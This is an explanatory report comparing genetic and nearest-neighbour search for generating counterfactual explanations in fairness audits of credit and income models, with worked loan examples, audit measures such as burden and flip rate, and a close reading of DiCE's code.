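# Genetic search and nearest-neighbour search for counterfactual explanations in fairness audits

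## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how does a fairness audit use one?

A counterfactual explanation is a profile similar to a person's own that receives the opposite decision from a decision model. Banks and insurers use such models to classify applicants using tabular data, in which each row is a person and each column is a feature such as income, occupation or hours worked. A fairness audit checks whether one of these models, called the audited model, treats groups differently based on a protected attribute such as sex, race or age. An auditor can use counterfactual explanations to examine how a rejected person's profile would have had to differ for the model to accept them, and whether those differences vary between groups.

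Auditors find these alternative profiles in two main ways. Genetic search builds new profiles by selecting, recombining and mutating a population of candidates. Nearest-neighbour search returns the closest real records that the model accepts.

### The closest profile with the opposite decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that a company could give counterfactual explanations to people affected by its automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns what the decision depended on without having to understand the internals of a model that may contain millions of variables.

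Write x for the person's profile, f for the audited model and d for a distance between profiles. The counterfactual is then the profile c that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

The solution lies at or just beyond the decision boundary, the surface in feature space that separates accepted from rejected profiles. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) state the problem this way in *CERTIFAI* and add a set of permitted values for each feature. They suggest fixing features such as race by permitting only the person's own value, which they call muting. Permitted ranges can also rule out unrealistic values. When they searched a diabetes dataset without ranges, one person's counterfactual lowered body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1. With ranges, the search lowered the person's glucose reading instead.

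The definition does not specify a distance, and the choice of distance affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade-point average, because its numerical range is much narrower than that of the exam score, and it produced averages of 8.4 and −1.6. They then divided the absolute difference in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a value and the median. With this distance, the search changed the exam scores and left the grade-point averages as they were. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) uses Gower's distance for tables that mix numbers and categories. It combines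 scaled numerical differences with a simple match or mismatch on each category.

Researchers judge a counterfactual by several properties. Validity means that the model gives c the desired decision. Proximity is the distance d(x, c), and sparsity is the number of features that differ between x and c; lower is better for both. Plausibility is how well c fits the distribution of real people. Cavus and Yardimci measure it by the distance from c to the nearest training record.

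A valid and close counterfactual can still be useless as advice. The documentation of DiCE, an open-source library for generating counterfactuals, gives the example of age, where 20 is an acceptable value but nobody can go from 22 to 20. In the literature, recourse means changes that a rejected person could make. An audit may assess recourse or only the model's behaviour, and in the second case an impossible change is still informative.

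An audit can use more than one counterfactual per person. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more helpful than the single closest one, since a person may have several ways to be accepted. One of the two main audit measures requires a set of them.

### Counterfactual fairness is a different idea

Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual fairness, a well-known definition of fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. A counterfactual explanation instead identifies which features would have to change for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues drew this contrast, and Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) repeat the warning in *On Explaining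 Unfairness*, their overview of the field.

The definition of Kusner and colleagues also requires a causal model, which a counterfactual explanation does not need. A causal model is a set of equations for how each feature arises from other features and from unobserved background factors. The analyst infers the person's background factors from the observed features, sets the protected attribute to its other value, and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the decision. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as assuming that the person's other features remain the same. This slightly overstates the formal definition, which holds constant only what does not causally depend on the protected attribute.

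Kusner and colleagues give an example involving red cars. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars, and members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour will overcharge members of that race. This is unfair under the causal definition, because if an overcharged driver had been of another race, the car might well have been another colour and the premium lower. A counterfactual explanation for the same driver would be the same profile with a car that is not red, which is correct but does not mention race.

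The two ideas can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier causal work, that a model can satisfy the definition of Kusner and colleagues and still make recourse harder for one group than for another.

### Models that do not use the protected attribute

Many lenders are not allowed to use race or sex in their decisions. Fairness under unawareness means that the model does not receive the protected attribute as an input. Kusner and colleagues treat this as a very simple definition of fairness, but point out that the remaining features can carry the same information. The insurer in the red-car example meets this definition, since it never records race.

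A feature that carries information about a protected attribute is a proxy. Fragkathoulas and colleagues list postcodes as a proxy for race, résumé keywords for gender and personality tests for disability. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) define a proxy as any subset of the permitted features from which some function can estimate the protected attribute, so several features can form a proxy together even if each looks harmless alone.

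Cornacchia and colleagues tested how much information about a protected attribute remains in the permitted features of standard datasets by training a second model, the sensitive-feature classifier, to predict the attribute from those features. On Adult, a dataset of US census records labelled by income, the classifiers predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.94. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers then removed the other sensitive features and every feature that had a correlation above 0.35 with any of them. Six features remained, and the AUC was still about 0.8. On the German Credit dataset, the best classifier reached only 0.71, and a neural network reached 0.51, which is close to guessing. Proxies are common, but their strength varies considerably between datasets.

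Because race is not an input here, the auditor cannot switch it and run the model again. The auditor can still compare approval rates between groups, but that does not show which features produced any difference. Even when the rates are equal, the model may reach its decisions differently for different people. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, found that credit models with balanced outcomes could still base their decisions on quite different features for different individuals.

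Counterfactuals can help an audit even when the model doesn't receive the sensitive feature, since they need only the permitted features and the model's outputs. Cornacchia and colleagues describe a young researcher, Anna, whose bank refuses her a loan. A generator alters the length of her employment contract, her monthly income and her recurring transactions until the bank's model approves the loan. The sensitive-feature classifier then labels the original profile as a woman's and the approved version as a man's. The bank's model never received Anna's sex, yet the changes that led to approval also made her profile more typical of men. That is a warning sign, but it is harder to determine how far it amounts to discrimination.

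*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses "under unawareness" in another sense, to mean that the assessor lacks the protected attribute. US credit card and car loan companies generally may not ask applicants their race, so regulators have estimated it from surname and address. The paper gives a toy example in which estimating group from address exaggerates the gap in approval rates. A lender approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood, where 70 residents belong to group a and 30 to group b, and no one in a low-income neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points, but an assessor who assigns each resident to the local majority group finds a gap of 100 points. A sensitive-feature classifier also guesses group from other features, and its mistakes can correlate with the decisions in the same way.

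### Burden

The simplest way to turn counterfactuals into a group comparison is to average their distances. Sharma and colleagues call this average the burden of a group:

burden(g) = average of d(x, c) over the rejected members of group g

If the burden is 12 for women and 7 for men, rejected women are further from acceptance on average than rejected men. Cavus and Yardimci report the difference between the groups, but set it to zero whenever the disadvantaged group has the lower burden, so their measure cannot show a disparity in the other direction. Auditors also have to decide whether to average over everyone the model rejected or only those it rejected wrongly, such as people who would have repaid the loan, a distinction made by Fragkathoulas and colleagues.

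Burden does not account for how many people in a group are rejected. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* with two groups of equal size. The model rejects 1,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, and the average distance to acceptance is the same in both. The groups have equal burden, although ten times as many people are rejected in the first. They propose multiplying the average by the group's rejection rate. With an average distance of 5, a group with half its members rejected would score 2.5, and a group with a tenth rejected would score 0.5.

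They also question whether distance measures effort at all. Two more years of steady employment may be easy for one applicant and close to impossible for another in precarious work, yet the number in the table is the same for both. They also use "burden" differently, following an older definition that covers only qualified people whom the model rejected. This report uses the word as Sharma and colleagues defined it.

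### Flip rate

Burden measures how far the counterfactuals lie from the person. The flip rate, which Cornacchia and colleagues call CFlips, measures whether they land in the other group. For a rejected person x with k counterfactuals,

flip rate(x) = (number of the k counterfactuals that the sensitive-feature classifier assigns to the other group) / k

A group's flip rate is the average over its rejected members, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. Cornacchia and colleagues generated 100 counterfactuals per person. In one of their tests on Adult, they audited a logistic regression using genetic search, and the flip rate was about 77% for women and 10% for men, a gap of 67 points. By their account, a fair model would have a gap near zero, even if both groups' flip rates were high.

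*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) calculates its measure only from rejected people whose group the classifier predicts correctly, so the result leaves out anyone whose profile is unusual for their group. The published gaps also have no sign, so they don't show which group's counterfactuals flipped more often. One model designed to reduce bias had a gap of 29 points on the Adult dataset because men's counterfactuals flipped more often than women's.

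The flip rate also does not account for distance, so a counterfactual that barely differs from the person counts as much as one that differs greatly. Cornacchia and colleagues therefore add a second score that ranks each person's counterfactuals and gives more weight to those near the top, which are broadly the most similar to the person.

### A loan example

A deliberately small case makes the choice between the two searches concrete. A model approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 50 (in thousands). It ignores tenure, the number of years in the current job. The distance between two profiles is the absolute difference in income plus the absolute difference in tenure, so a thousand in income counts the same as a year in the job. The lender's file holds four records:

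| Record | Group | Income | Tenure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant a | A | 45 | 10 | Rejected |
| Applicant b | B | 45 | 2 | Rejected |
| Approved record | A | 51 | 10 | Approved |
| Approved record | B | 58 | 2 | Approved |

Under the formal definition, the counterfactual is the closest profile that the model approves, which is (50, 10) for a and (50, 2) for b. Each requires 5 more in income and no change in tenure, so the burden is 5 for both groups.

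Neither of those profiles is in the file. Genetic search invents an alternative profile, while nearest-neighbour search takes one from the file. The records that nearest-neighbour search can choose from are called its reference pool, which here contains only two people. DiCE offers both methods, and Cornacchia and colleagues ran both. Cavus and Yardimci compared an evolutionary search with retrieval of real records on credit and income data, and found that the burden gap between groups depended on which method they used. In the loan example, an invented profile for b can have an income of 50, whereas the only approved person on file with b's tenure earns 58.

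## How does genetic search build a counterfactual?

An auditor usually cannot work backwards from an approval to the profiles that would receive one, and trying every profile is impractical because even ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. One exact method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula and solves it for a close counterfactual. But *GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) reports that MACE took about 30 minutes on average to explain a single decision by a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

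Genetic search does not guarantee finding the closest profile, but it is much faster than methods that do. It needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it on any model they can query. The search keeps a population of candidate profiles and improves it over rounds called generations, loosely imitating natural selection.

### The steps of the algorithm

The version that Sharma and colleagues designed for CERTIFAI is a good starting point because it is simple:

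1. Starting population: generate random profiles within the permitted ranges and keep those that the audited model accepts.
2. Fitness function: score each candidate by 1/d(x, c), so that candidates closer to the person score higher.
3. Selection: choose the candidates with the best scores.
4. Mutation: change some feature values arbitrarily in a proportion of the chosen candidates (the mutation probability is 0.2).
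5. Crossover: swap some feature values between candidates (the crossover probability is 0.5).
6. Stopping rule: discard any candidate that the model rejects, score the rest, and repeat from step 3 until the maximum number of generations. Then return the fittest candidate, or several if the user asked for them.

Crossover combines good values that different candidates already have, while mutation introduces values that no candidate has yet. If the mutation step is faulty, a genetic search can do little more than reshuffle the values in its starting population, which matters for the software that auditors use.

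### One generation on the loan example

The model in the loan example approves any applicant with an income of at least 50 and ignores tenure. Suppose the random start gives both applicants the same four accepted profiles: (54, 14), (60, 9), (52, 20) and (62, 3). The table shows one generation for each applicant, with each profile followed by its distance to that applicant.

| Step | Applicant a (45, 10) | Applicant b (45, 2) |
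|---|---|---|
| Score | (54, 14): 13; (60, 9): 16; (52, 20): 17; (62, 3): 24 | (62, 3): 18; (54, 14): 21; (60, 9): 22; (52, 20): 25 |
| Select the closest two | (54, 14) and (60, 9) | (62, 3) and (54, 14) |
| Mutate the income in a copy of one | (60, 9) becomes (48, 9): 4, but rejected | (62, 3) becomes (51, 3): 7 |
| Cross over by swapping tenures | (54, 9): 10; (60, 14): 19 | (54, 3): 10; (62, 14): 29 |
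| Best accepted profile | (54, 9): 10 | (51, 3): 7 |

The mutated profile (48, 9) is the closest candidate to applicant a, but the search discards it because its income is below 50. The same kind of mutation happened to work for applicant b. An auditor who stopped here would report a burden of 10 for one group and 7 for the other, although the model treats the two applicants identically.

Running the search for more generations removes this gap. Every accepted profile has an income of at least 50, so no candidate is closer than 5. Any candidate further away has an income above 50 or a tenure that differs from the applicant's, and some mutation or crossover can bring it closer. If the search also keeps its best candidate from each generation, the best distance never rises, and it tends to 5 for both applicants.

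For real models, the closest counterfactual is usually unknown. Schleich and colleagues therefore tested their genetic search, GeCo, on artificial classifiers for which they knew it. Each classifier had between 1 and 12 thresholds and accepted only profiles that passed all of them. For 100 credit records that failed every threshold, GeCo always found an accepted profile at close to the minimum distance. This is encouraging, though a set of separate thresholds is much more regular than the decision boundary of a neural network.

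### What the search minimises

CERTIFAI minimises distance alone, so small changes to six features can beat one larger change to a single feature. GeCo favours profiles that change few features. Its distance is a weighted combination of the share of features that change, the average change and the largest single change, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Schleich and colleagues then score each candidate as follows, where M(c) is the model's score for c between 0 and 1, and a lower result is better:

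score(c) = d(x, c) if the model accepts c

score(c) = d(x, c) + 1 + (1 − M(c)) if the model rejects c

The added 1 ranks every accepted candidate above every rejected one. CERTIFAI discards all rejected candidates, but here they can survive and lead to accepted ones in later generations. The last term favours rejected candidates that are nearer to acceptance.

GeCo also explores simple changes first. Its starting population is copies of the rejected person, each with one feature or one group of linked features changed. Each mutation then changes one more feature or group. Crossover merges good candidates that change different features, for example the best one that changes age with the best one that changes education and income. The search keeps the 100 fittest candidates in each generation and stops when the best five are all accepted and none is new in that generation.

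On a Taiwanese credit card dataset, GeCo's counterfactuals changed 1.27 features on average, against 3.15 for CERTIFAI. However, CERTIFAI's code was not public, so Schleich and colleagues wrote their own version. They found the original description of the starting population unclear and used the accepted records in the dataset, whereas Sharma and colleagues describe random profiles. The rewritten CERTIFAI returned no counterfactual for a 49-year-old woman in the Adult census data who worked 16 hours a week in a service job. No high-income record in the data satisfied all of the constraints for her, so the search had no starting population. GeCo found a counterfactual for her by changing only her capital gains, from 0 to 4,787.

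Both designs end up ranking candidates by one number, which requires a decision about how much one extra changed feature is worth in distance. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that such weights are hard to choose in advance. Their method, MOC, keeps four quantities separate and tries to make all of them small:

- the gap between the model's prediction and the desired range
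- the Gower distance from the person
- the number of changed features
- the Gower distance from the nearest observed record, as a measure of plausibility

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. MOC returns a Pareto set, the candidates that no other candidate dominates. It finds them by adapting a standard algorithm called NSGA-II. In each generation, the algorithm puts the undominated candidates in a first front, then the undominated candidates among the rest in a second, and so on. Candidates in earlier fronts are more likely to survive. Within a front, the algorithm favours candidates that are unlike their neighbours. Dandl and colleagues changed this step to compare feature values as well as scores. This helps the final set include different routes to acceptance.

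In a demonstration on the German Credit data, a 22-year-old woman wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months, and the model gave her a 41% chance of being a good risk. MOC returned 136 candidates, of which 82 reached the 50% needed for a good rating. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% of them also changed the amount. The other 54 candidates were compromises that the model still classed as bad risks, so an auditor has to remove such candidates from a Pareto set before calculating burden or flip rate.

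The auditor must still choose among the accepted profiles in the set. In the loan example, applicant a's undominated accepted profiles have a tenure of 10 and incomes from 50 to 51, because a real approved record with that tenure has an income of 51. Applicant b's have a tenure of 2 and incomes from 50 to 58, because the nearest approved record with that tenure has an income of 58. Plausibility is measured here without the applicant's own record. Choosing the closest profile from each set gives a burden of 5 for both groups, while choosing the most plausible gives 6 for a's group and 13 for b's.

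To test how much the evolution itself contributes, Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with random search, which tries many profiles without evolving them. Both used the same population size and number of generations, on ten datasets and five kinds of model. Every version of MOC did better on average at every generation, and the advantage was clearest on datasets with many features.

### Where the search may look

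Genetic search creates new profiles, but all three designs allow limits on the search, and they limit different things.

CERTIFAI limits the values of each feature separately but doesn't restrict their combinations, so it permits a candidate aged 20 with 30 years of tenure if both numbers are within their ranges.

GeCo gives a feature only values that occur in a dataset, and it tries common values more often than rare ones. The analyst can group features such as education and income, so that GeCo uses only combinations that occur in some record. The analyst can also use a small constraint language to write rules about how the counterfactual may differ from the person. These rules might keep gender fixed, forbid a lower age, or require anyone who gains a higher level of education to become more than four years older. If GeCo gives a 22-year-old a higher degree, it replaces the age with one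 above 26 to satisfy the last rule.

MOC lets users fix features and cap numerical values, much as CERTIFAI does. It can also use the model and the data to guide the search, through two optional steps. When it creates the first candidates, it is more likely to change the features that most influence the person's prediction. When it mutates a feature, it can draw a value that is typical for someone with the candidate's other features. But plausibility is still an objective in MOC rather than a requirement, so the search can accept a less plausible counterfactual that does better on the other three objectives. In one of Dandl and colleagues' examples, from a diabetes dataset, a returned counterfactual lowered a patient's plasma glucose from 120 to about 3.

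These limits can change the result of an audit. The loan file contains incomes of 45, 51 and 58 and tenures of 2 and 10. With the model unchanged, the closest permitted profiles are:

| What a candidate may contain | Applicant a | Applicant b |
|---|---|---|
| Any income and any tenure | (50, 10): 5 | (50, 2): 5 |
| Incomes and tenures on file, in any combination | (51, 10): 6 | (51, 2): 6 |
| Only combinations on file | (51, 10): 6 | (58, 2): 13 |

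CERTIFAI with wide ranges matches the top row. GeCo matches the middle row, or the bottom row if the analyst groups income with tenure. A burden gap of 7 then appears in a model that ignores both tenure and group membership. To interpret an audit's results, readers therefore need to know which values and combinations the search could use, as well as that it was genetic.

### The genetic method in DiCE

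Cornacchia and colleagues ran their audits with the genetic method in DiCE, whose code is public, rather than with CERTIFAI, GeCo or MOC. The description below is based on *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_genetic*, which InterpretML, the open-source project behind DiCE, publishes on its documentation site without a release number. DiCE's method and GeCo start the search from different points and rank candidates differently, although a comment at the top of the code describes it as similar to GeCo.

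By default, DiCE starts from the real records nearest to the rejected person among those that the model accepts. It finds them with a KD-tree, an index for looking up nearby records quickly. The starting population is ten times the number of counterfactuals requested, so if an auditor requests 100 per person, the search begins with up to 1,000 accepted records. If the data contain fewer distinct ones, the code fills the remaining places with random profiles that the model accepts. Users can also choose an entirely random start.

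DiCE then ranks candidates by a loss, where lower is better:

loss(c) = validity penalty + 0.2 × distance + 0.2 × share of features changed

The validity penalty is zero once the model predicts acceptance. The distance covers only numerical features, so a change of occupation counts in the last term but not in the distance. Unlike GeCo, DiCE doesn't rank every accepted candidate above the rejected ones, so a candidate that the model narrowly rejects can score better than an accepted one that changes more features. The code removes rejected candidates at the end, so it may return fewer counterfactuals than the user requested.

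Users can also set a diversity weight, documented as making the counterfactuals more diverse. Its default is 5.0, far larger than the other weights. The code stores this number, but the loss has no diversity term, so changing the weight does not affect the ranking. The method removes exact duplicates and returns the best-scoring candidates that remain. These may still be near copies of one another. If 100 counterfactuals are small variations on five profiles, the flip rate looks more precise than it is.

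The code also appears to choose parents incorrectly. Before choosing them, it removes duplicates with a function that also sorts the profiles by their feature values, starting with the first column. It then draws parents from the first half of this sorted list, although a comment in the code describes them as coming from the fittest half of the population. This step does not use the fitness ranking, which is in a separate list. If the first column is age, the parents come from the younger half of the population. Fitness still has some influence, because the best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation. When the user requests 100 counterfactuals, the best 100 of the 1,000 candidates are kept, and the parents' children fill the other 900 places.

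For each feature, a child has a 40% chance of taking the first parent's value, a 40% chance of taking the second parent's value and a 20% chance of mutating. Mutation works as expected for categorical features, picking any permitted value. For numerical features, the code draws a random number but uses the minimum as both bounds, so the result is always the lowest permitted value. The upper bound should presumably be the maximum, as it is in the part of the same file that creates random starting profiles.

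Because of the default start and the faulty mutation, a number in a DiCE counterfactual either comes from an accepted record or is the lowest permitted value, apart from features the user has fixed and values from any random profiles added to fill the starting population. The method therefore largely recombines the values of real people who were accepted. In the loan example, it would start from (51, 10) and (58, 2), and crossover could produce (51, 2). A file of four records would certainly need random profiles too, but without them the best distance would be 6 for both applicants, and no number of generations would produce an income of 50, since no record has one.

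The faults may affect groups unequally. In this file, mutation can reset a candidate's tenure to applicant b's 2 but never to applicant a's 10. If members of one group more often have the lowest value of a feature, the faulty mutation will tend to move candidates towards that group and away from the other. No published audit seems to have measured this effect, which could be small in a large, dense set of records.

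It is less certain which releases contain these lines. pepy.tech's *dice-ml* page lists version 0.12, from July 2025, as the latest. InterpretML's *Releases* page mentions updates to the genetic algorithm in an early version, but the notes up to version 0.11 do not describe a fix for any of these points. The titles of issues and code changes 341 to 443 in Ecosyste.ms' *interpretml/DiCE issues and pull requests*, which run to about autumn 2024, do not describe one either. In three of those titles, users reported that the feature weights, a related part of the loss, did not work, led to an abnormal loss or caused an error. Because these records may omit some faults and fixes, auditors can check their installed copy by reading four short functions: the one that sets the defaults, `compute_loss`, `mate` and `find_counterfactuals`.

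The published audits are harder to check. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) names DiCE's genetic strategy and the number of counterfactuals, but not the starting population. A companion paper by Cornacchia and colleagues contrasts the genetic strategy, which generates new samples, with DiCE's nearest-neighbour strategy, which chooses existing ones. If the researchers used the default starting population and a version of DiCE with the faulty mutation, the two strategies differ less than this contrast suggests. The genetic profiles would be new combinations of mostly existing values, and both strategies would begin with the same accepted records, so some agreement between their results would be unsurprising.

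### Randomness and the number of queries

Two runs of a genetic search on the same person can return different counterfactuals, because the starting profiles, the mutations and the pairings all involve chance. For burden, the resulting error goes in only one direction. A search can miss the closest accepted profile and return one further away, but it cannot return one closer than the closest. So:

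measured burden(g) = true burden(g) + average excess distance in group g

The measured gap between two groups is the true gap plus the difference between their average excesses. In the one-generation trace, the excess was 5 for applicant a and 2 for applicant b, and that difference of 3 was the entire measured gap. Random differences like this tend to cancel out over many people, but if the search generally works less well in the part of the feature space where one group's members are, that group's measured burden will be too high however many people the audit includes.

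To repeat a run exactly, an auditor has to fix the seed of the random number generator. DiCE's random method takes a seed argument (InterpretML, *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_random*), but its genetic method does not. The genetic method draws from two generators, Python's own and that of the numerical library NumPy, so the auditor has to seed both before each run.

The searches also differ greatly in how many profiles they test on the model. MOC's benchmark used 20 candidates per generation for 175 generations, or about 3,500 profiles per person. GeCo examined about 15,300 candidates per person on Adult and 18,100 on the Taiwanese credit data. It needed fewer than five generations on average because each generation is large. CERTIFAI's population is the square of the number of features, capped at 30,000. With 12 features and the 300 generations that Schleich and colleagues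 used, it tests about 43,000 profiles, plus those that the model rejects while the search assembles its starting population.

The amount of computation DiCE needs depends on how soon it stops. The code allows 500 generations but ends earlier if the best loss has changed by no more than 0.01 for five generations in a row and all of the leading candidates are accepted. For 100 counterfactuals per person, DiCE scores between about 6,000 and 500,000 profiles. It measures improvement only by the best candidate's loss, so the search can stop while the other 99, which count just as much in a flip rate, are still getting closer to the person.

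Auditing 1,000 rejected applicants at GeCo's rate on Adult would require about 15 million model evaluations. GeCo took less than 300 milliseconds per person when run alongside the model, so the audit would take about five minutes. The same search could be slow or expensive for an outside auditor who has to send each profile to a lender's system over a network.

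## How does nearest-neighbour search choose a counterfactual?

Nearest-neighbour search selects a counterfactual from a reference pool of real records instead of building one. This is simpler than genetic search, but the result depends heavily on how the auditor measures distance and which records are in the pool.

### The steps of the search

The code that DiCE publishes for its nearest-neighbour method follows these steps:

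1. Run the audited model over every record in the pool.
2. Keep the records that the model accepts.
3. Convert each category into columns of zeros and ones, so that every record becomes a list of numbers.
4. Store these lists in an index called a KD-tree.
5. Convert the rejected person's profile in the same way and look up the closest records.

A KD-tree divides the records into smaller and smaller regions. It might split them at the median income, then split each half at its own median tenure, and continue until each region holds only a few records. The search first measures the distance from the applicant to each record in the applicant's region. It then skips any region whose nearest edge is further away than the best records found so far. This saves time and gives the same answer as comparing the applicant with every record.

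Apart from ties, the same model and pool always give the same result, so the auditor doesn't need to fix a random seed. The search can also take little compute, because the model has to evaluate each record in the pool only once for all applicants. An auditor who writes the search from scratch can therefore audit 1,000 people against the 45,222 records of the Adult census data with only 45,222 model evaluations. DiCE's code rebuilds the tree for every applicant, so the same audit takes about 45 million evaluations, three times as many as GeCo's genetic search would need.

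### The search on the loan example

The lender's file contains two approved records, (51, 10) from group A and (58, 2) from group B. The distance is again the difference in income plus the difference in tenure:

| Approved record | Group | Distance from applicant a (45, 10) | Distance from applicant b (45, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (51, 10) | A | 6 | 14 |
| (58, 2) | B | 21 | 13 |

Suppose the sensitive-feature classifier assigns both approved records to the correct group. If the auditor requests one counterfactual per person (k = 1), each applicant gets the closer record, which is from their own group, so both flip rates are 0. With k = 2, each applicant gets both records, so both flip rates are one half.

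Applicant b's two options are almost equally far away, so a small change in the data can change which one the search picks. If the approved member of group B earned 60 instead of 58, that record would be 15 away from b, and (51, 10) would be the closest at 14. With k = 1, b's flip rate would jump from 0 to 1 while a's stayed at 0. The gap between the groups would therefore grow from 0 to 100 percentage points, even though the model had not changed. Burden changes less here, because b's distance rises only from 13 to 14.

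### What counts as close

Changing the distance measure can have the same effect as changing the file. The table shows how far applicant b is from the two original records under five measures:

| Distance measure | To (51, 10) | To (58, 2) | Closest to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands plus tenure in years | 14 | 13 | (58, 2) |
| Same units, straight-line distance | 10 | 13 | (51, 10) |
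| Income in single units of currency plus tenure in years | 6,008 | 13,000 | (51, 10) |
| Income in thousands plus tenure in months | 102 | 13 | (58, 2) |
| Each difference divided by the feature's range on file, then added | 1.46 | 1 | (58, 2) |

Applicant a's closest record is (51, 10) under all five. With k = 1, the gap in flip rates is therefore either 0 or 100 points, depending on a choice unrelated to the model.

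DiCE leaves numbers in their original units, and the KD-tree software it uses measures straight-line distance by default. A change of category turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the squared distance. On its own, any such change therefore counts as much as a difference of about 1.4 in a numerical feature. Moving from a bachelor's degree to a master's, or from single to married, counts as much as about 1.4 years of age. If income were recorded in dollars, a difference of $2 would outweigh a change of occupation. Auditors can avoid this by scaling the numerical features first, for example by dividing each by its median absolute deviation.

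DiCE version 0.7 also appears to compare the wrong category columns. The tree's columns follow the order of the dataset, but the code creates columns for the applicant's own categories first and adds the missing ones at the end, without reordering them to match the tree.

DiCE's tutorial *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* shows the possible effect of this fault. It searches the Adult data for counterfactuals for a 27-year-old single man in a blue-collar job whose predicted income is low. His six category columns would line up with the tree's four columns for type of employer and its first two for education (associate and bachelor's degrees). Since everyone has exactly one type of employer, only the education columns would affect the distance, making people with either degree seem closer to him. All five high-income profiles that the tutorial prints for him have one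 of these degrees. This is consistent with the fault but doesn't prove it, because the model may simply favour people with more education. An auditor can remove the doubt by reordering the applicant's columns before the search.

### Which records belong in the pool

The pool should contain records that the model accepts, which may differ from those with a favourable true label. On Cornacchia and colleagues' reduced version of the Adult data, a neural network predicted a high income for only 38% of the people in the test set who had one. If an auditor filled the pool with everyone labelled as high-income, the model would reject about 62% of the records, so they would not be counterfactuals.

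The opposite error is less serious. About a quarter of the people the neural network accepted did not have a high income, but they are still valid counterfactuals because the audit concerns what the model accepts. An auditor who wants to give applicants advice might leave them out, since copying a profile that the model accepted by mistake is unlikely to make an applicant creditworthy.

The pool can come from the model's training data or from held-out data. Flexible models such as random forests often fit their training records more closely than new ones, so a model may accept a training record only because it has memorised the label, and would reject a new applicant with nearly the same profile. Held-out records avoid this problem, but there are usually far fewer of them. Cornacchia and colleagues kept 10% of each dataset for testing, which gave about 4,500 test records and 40,700 training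 records for Adult. The nearest accepted record tends to be further away in a smaller pool. DiCE searches whatever table the user supplies, and its tutorial supplies the whole dataset, so that pool contains both training and held-out records.

Nearest-neighbour search needs the lender's records, which outside auditors may not have. DiCE blocks the search in its private-data mode because the user provides only the names and ranges of the features. A lender that has the records still faces a privacy problem, since every unedited result is a real person's profile and can't simply be shown to a rejected applicant.

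### Related searches

Several other methods also start from real records, but not all of them return one. The simplest returns the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest record in a different class. The term comes from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that handles new cases by comparing them with stored ones. If "class" means the true label, the auditor still has to check that the model accepts the record. Google's What-If Tool, an interactive program for exploring a model's predictions, defines class by the model's prediction instead. A user selects a person and sees the closest record that received the opposite prediction.

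NICE finds a nearby accepted record, then copies its values into the rejected person's profile one feature at a time until the model accepts the result. In the version of the loan file where group B's approved member earns 60, applicant b's nearest accepted record is (51, 10). Copying only the income gives (51, 2), which the model approves. This reduces the distance from 14 to 6, but nobody on file has that profile. NICE can therefore produce recombined profiles, as a genetic search does, even though it begins with a neighbour.

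FACE also uses a real record as the counterfactual, but requires a path of small steps to it from the rejected person. It searches for this path in a graph that links records. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to fairness audits. Its graph has a link from one record to another only if the change is feasible (it doesn't alter race, for instance) and its cost is below a limit. A record counts as a possible counterfactual for a person only if a chain of these links leads from the person to that record.

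Suppose that in the original loan file no step may exceed 8 and that applicants can increase their tenure. Applicant a can reach (51, 10) directly, at a distance of 6. Applicant b can't reach its nearest neighbour, the group B record at (58, 2), which is 13 away. But b can move to a's profile, which is 8 away, and from there to (51, 10), so the only record b can reach is the one from group A. If the limit were 7, b would have no counterfactual.

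The graph should also favour paths through regions where many people resemble each step, which makes the intermediate profiles more believable. Fragkathoulas and colleagues set the weight of a link to its cost multiplied by the estimated density of records around its midpoint. Taken literally, this formula would penalise paths through crowded regions, contrary to the stated aim, so the weight presumably needs to fall as density rises.

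FACEGroup also differs by selecting at most k accepted records for a whole group, rather than the best record for each person. One version reaches as many rejected members as possible within a cost limit, while the other reaches a required share of them and keeps the largest cost as low as possible. In the loan example with a maximum step of 8, one record, (51, 10), serves both applicants. Because members share a few records, a person's assigned counterfactual may not be the closest one available, so average distances from FACEGroup are not directly comparable with a burden calculated from individual neighbours.

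| Search | What it returns | Is the result a real record? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | The closest record in a different class | Yes |
| What-If Tool | The closest record with the opposite prediction | Yes |
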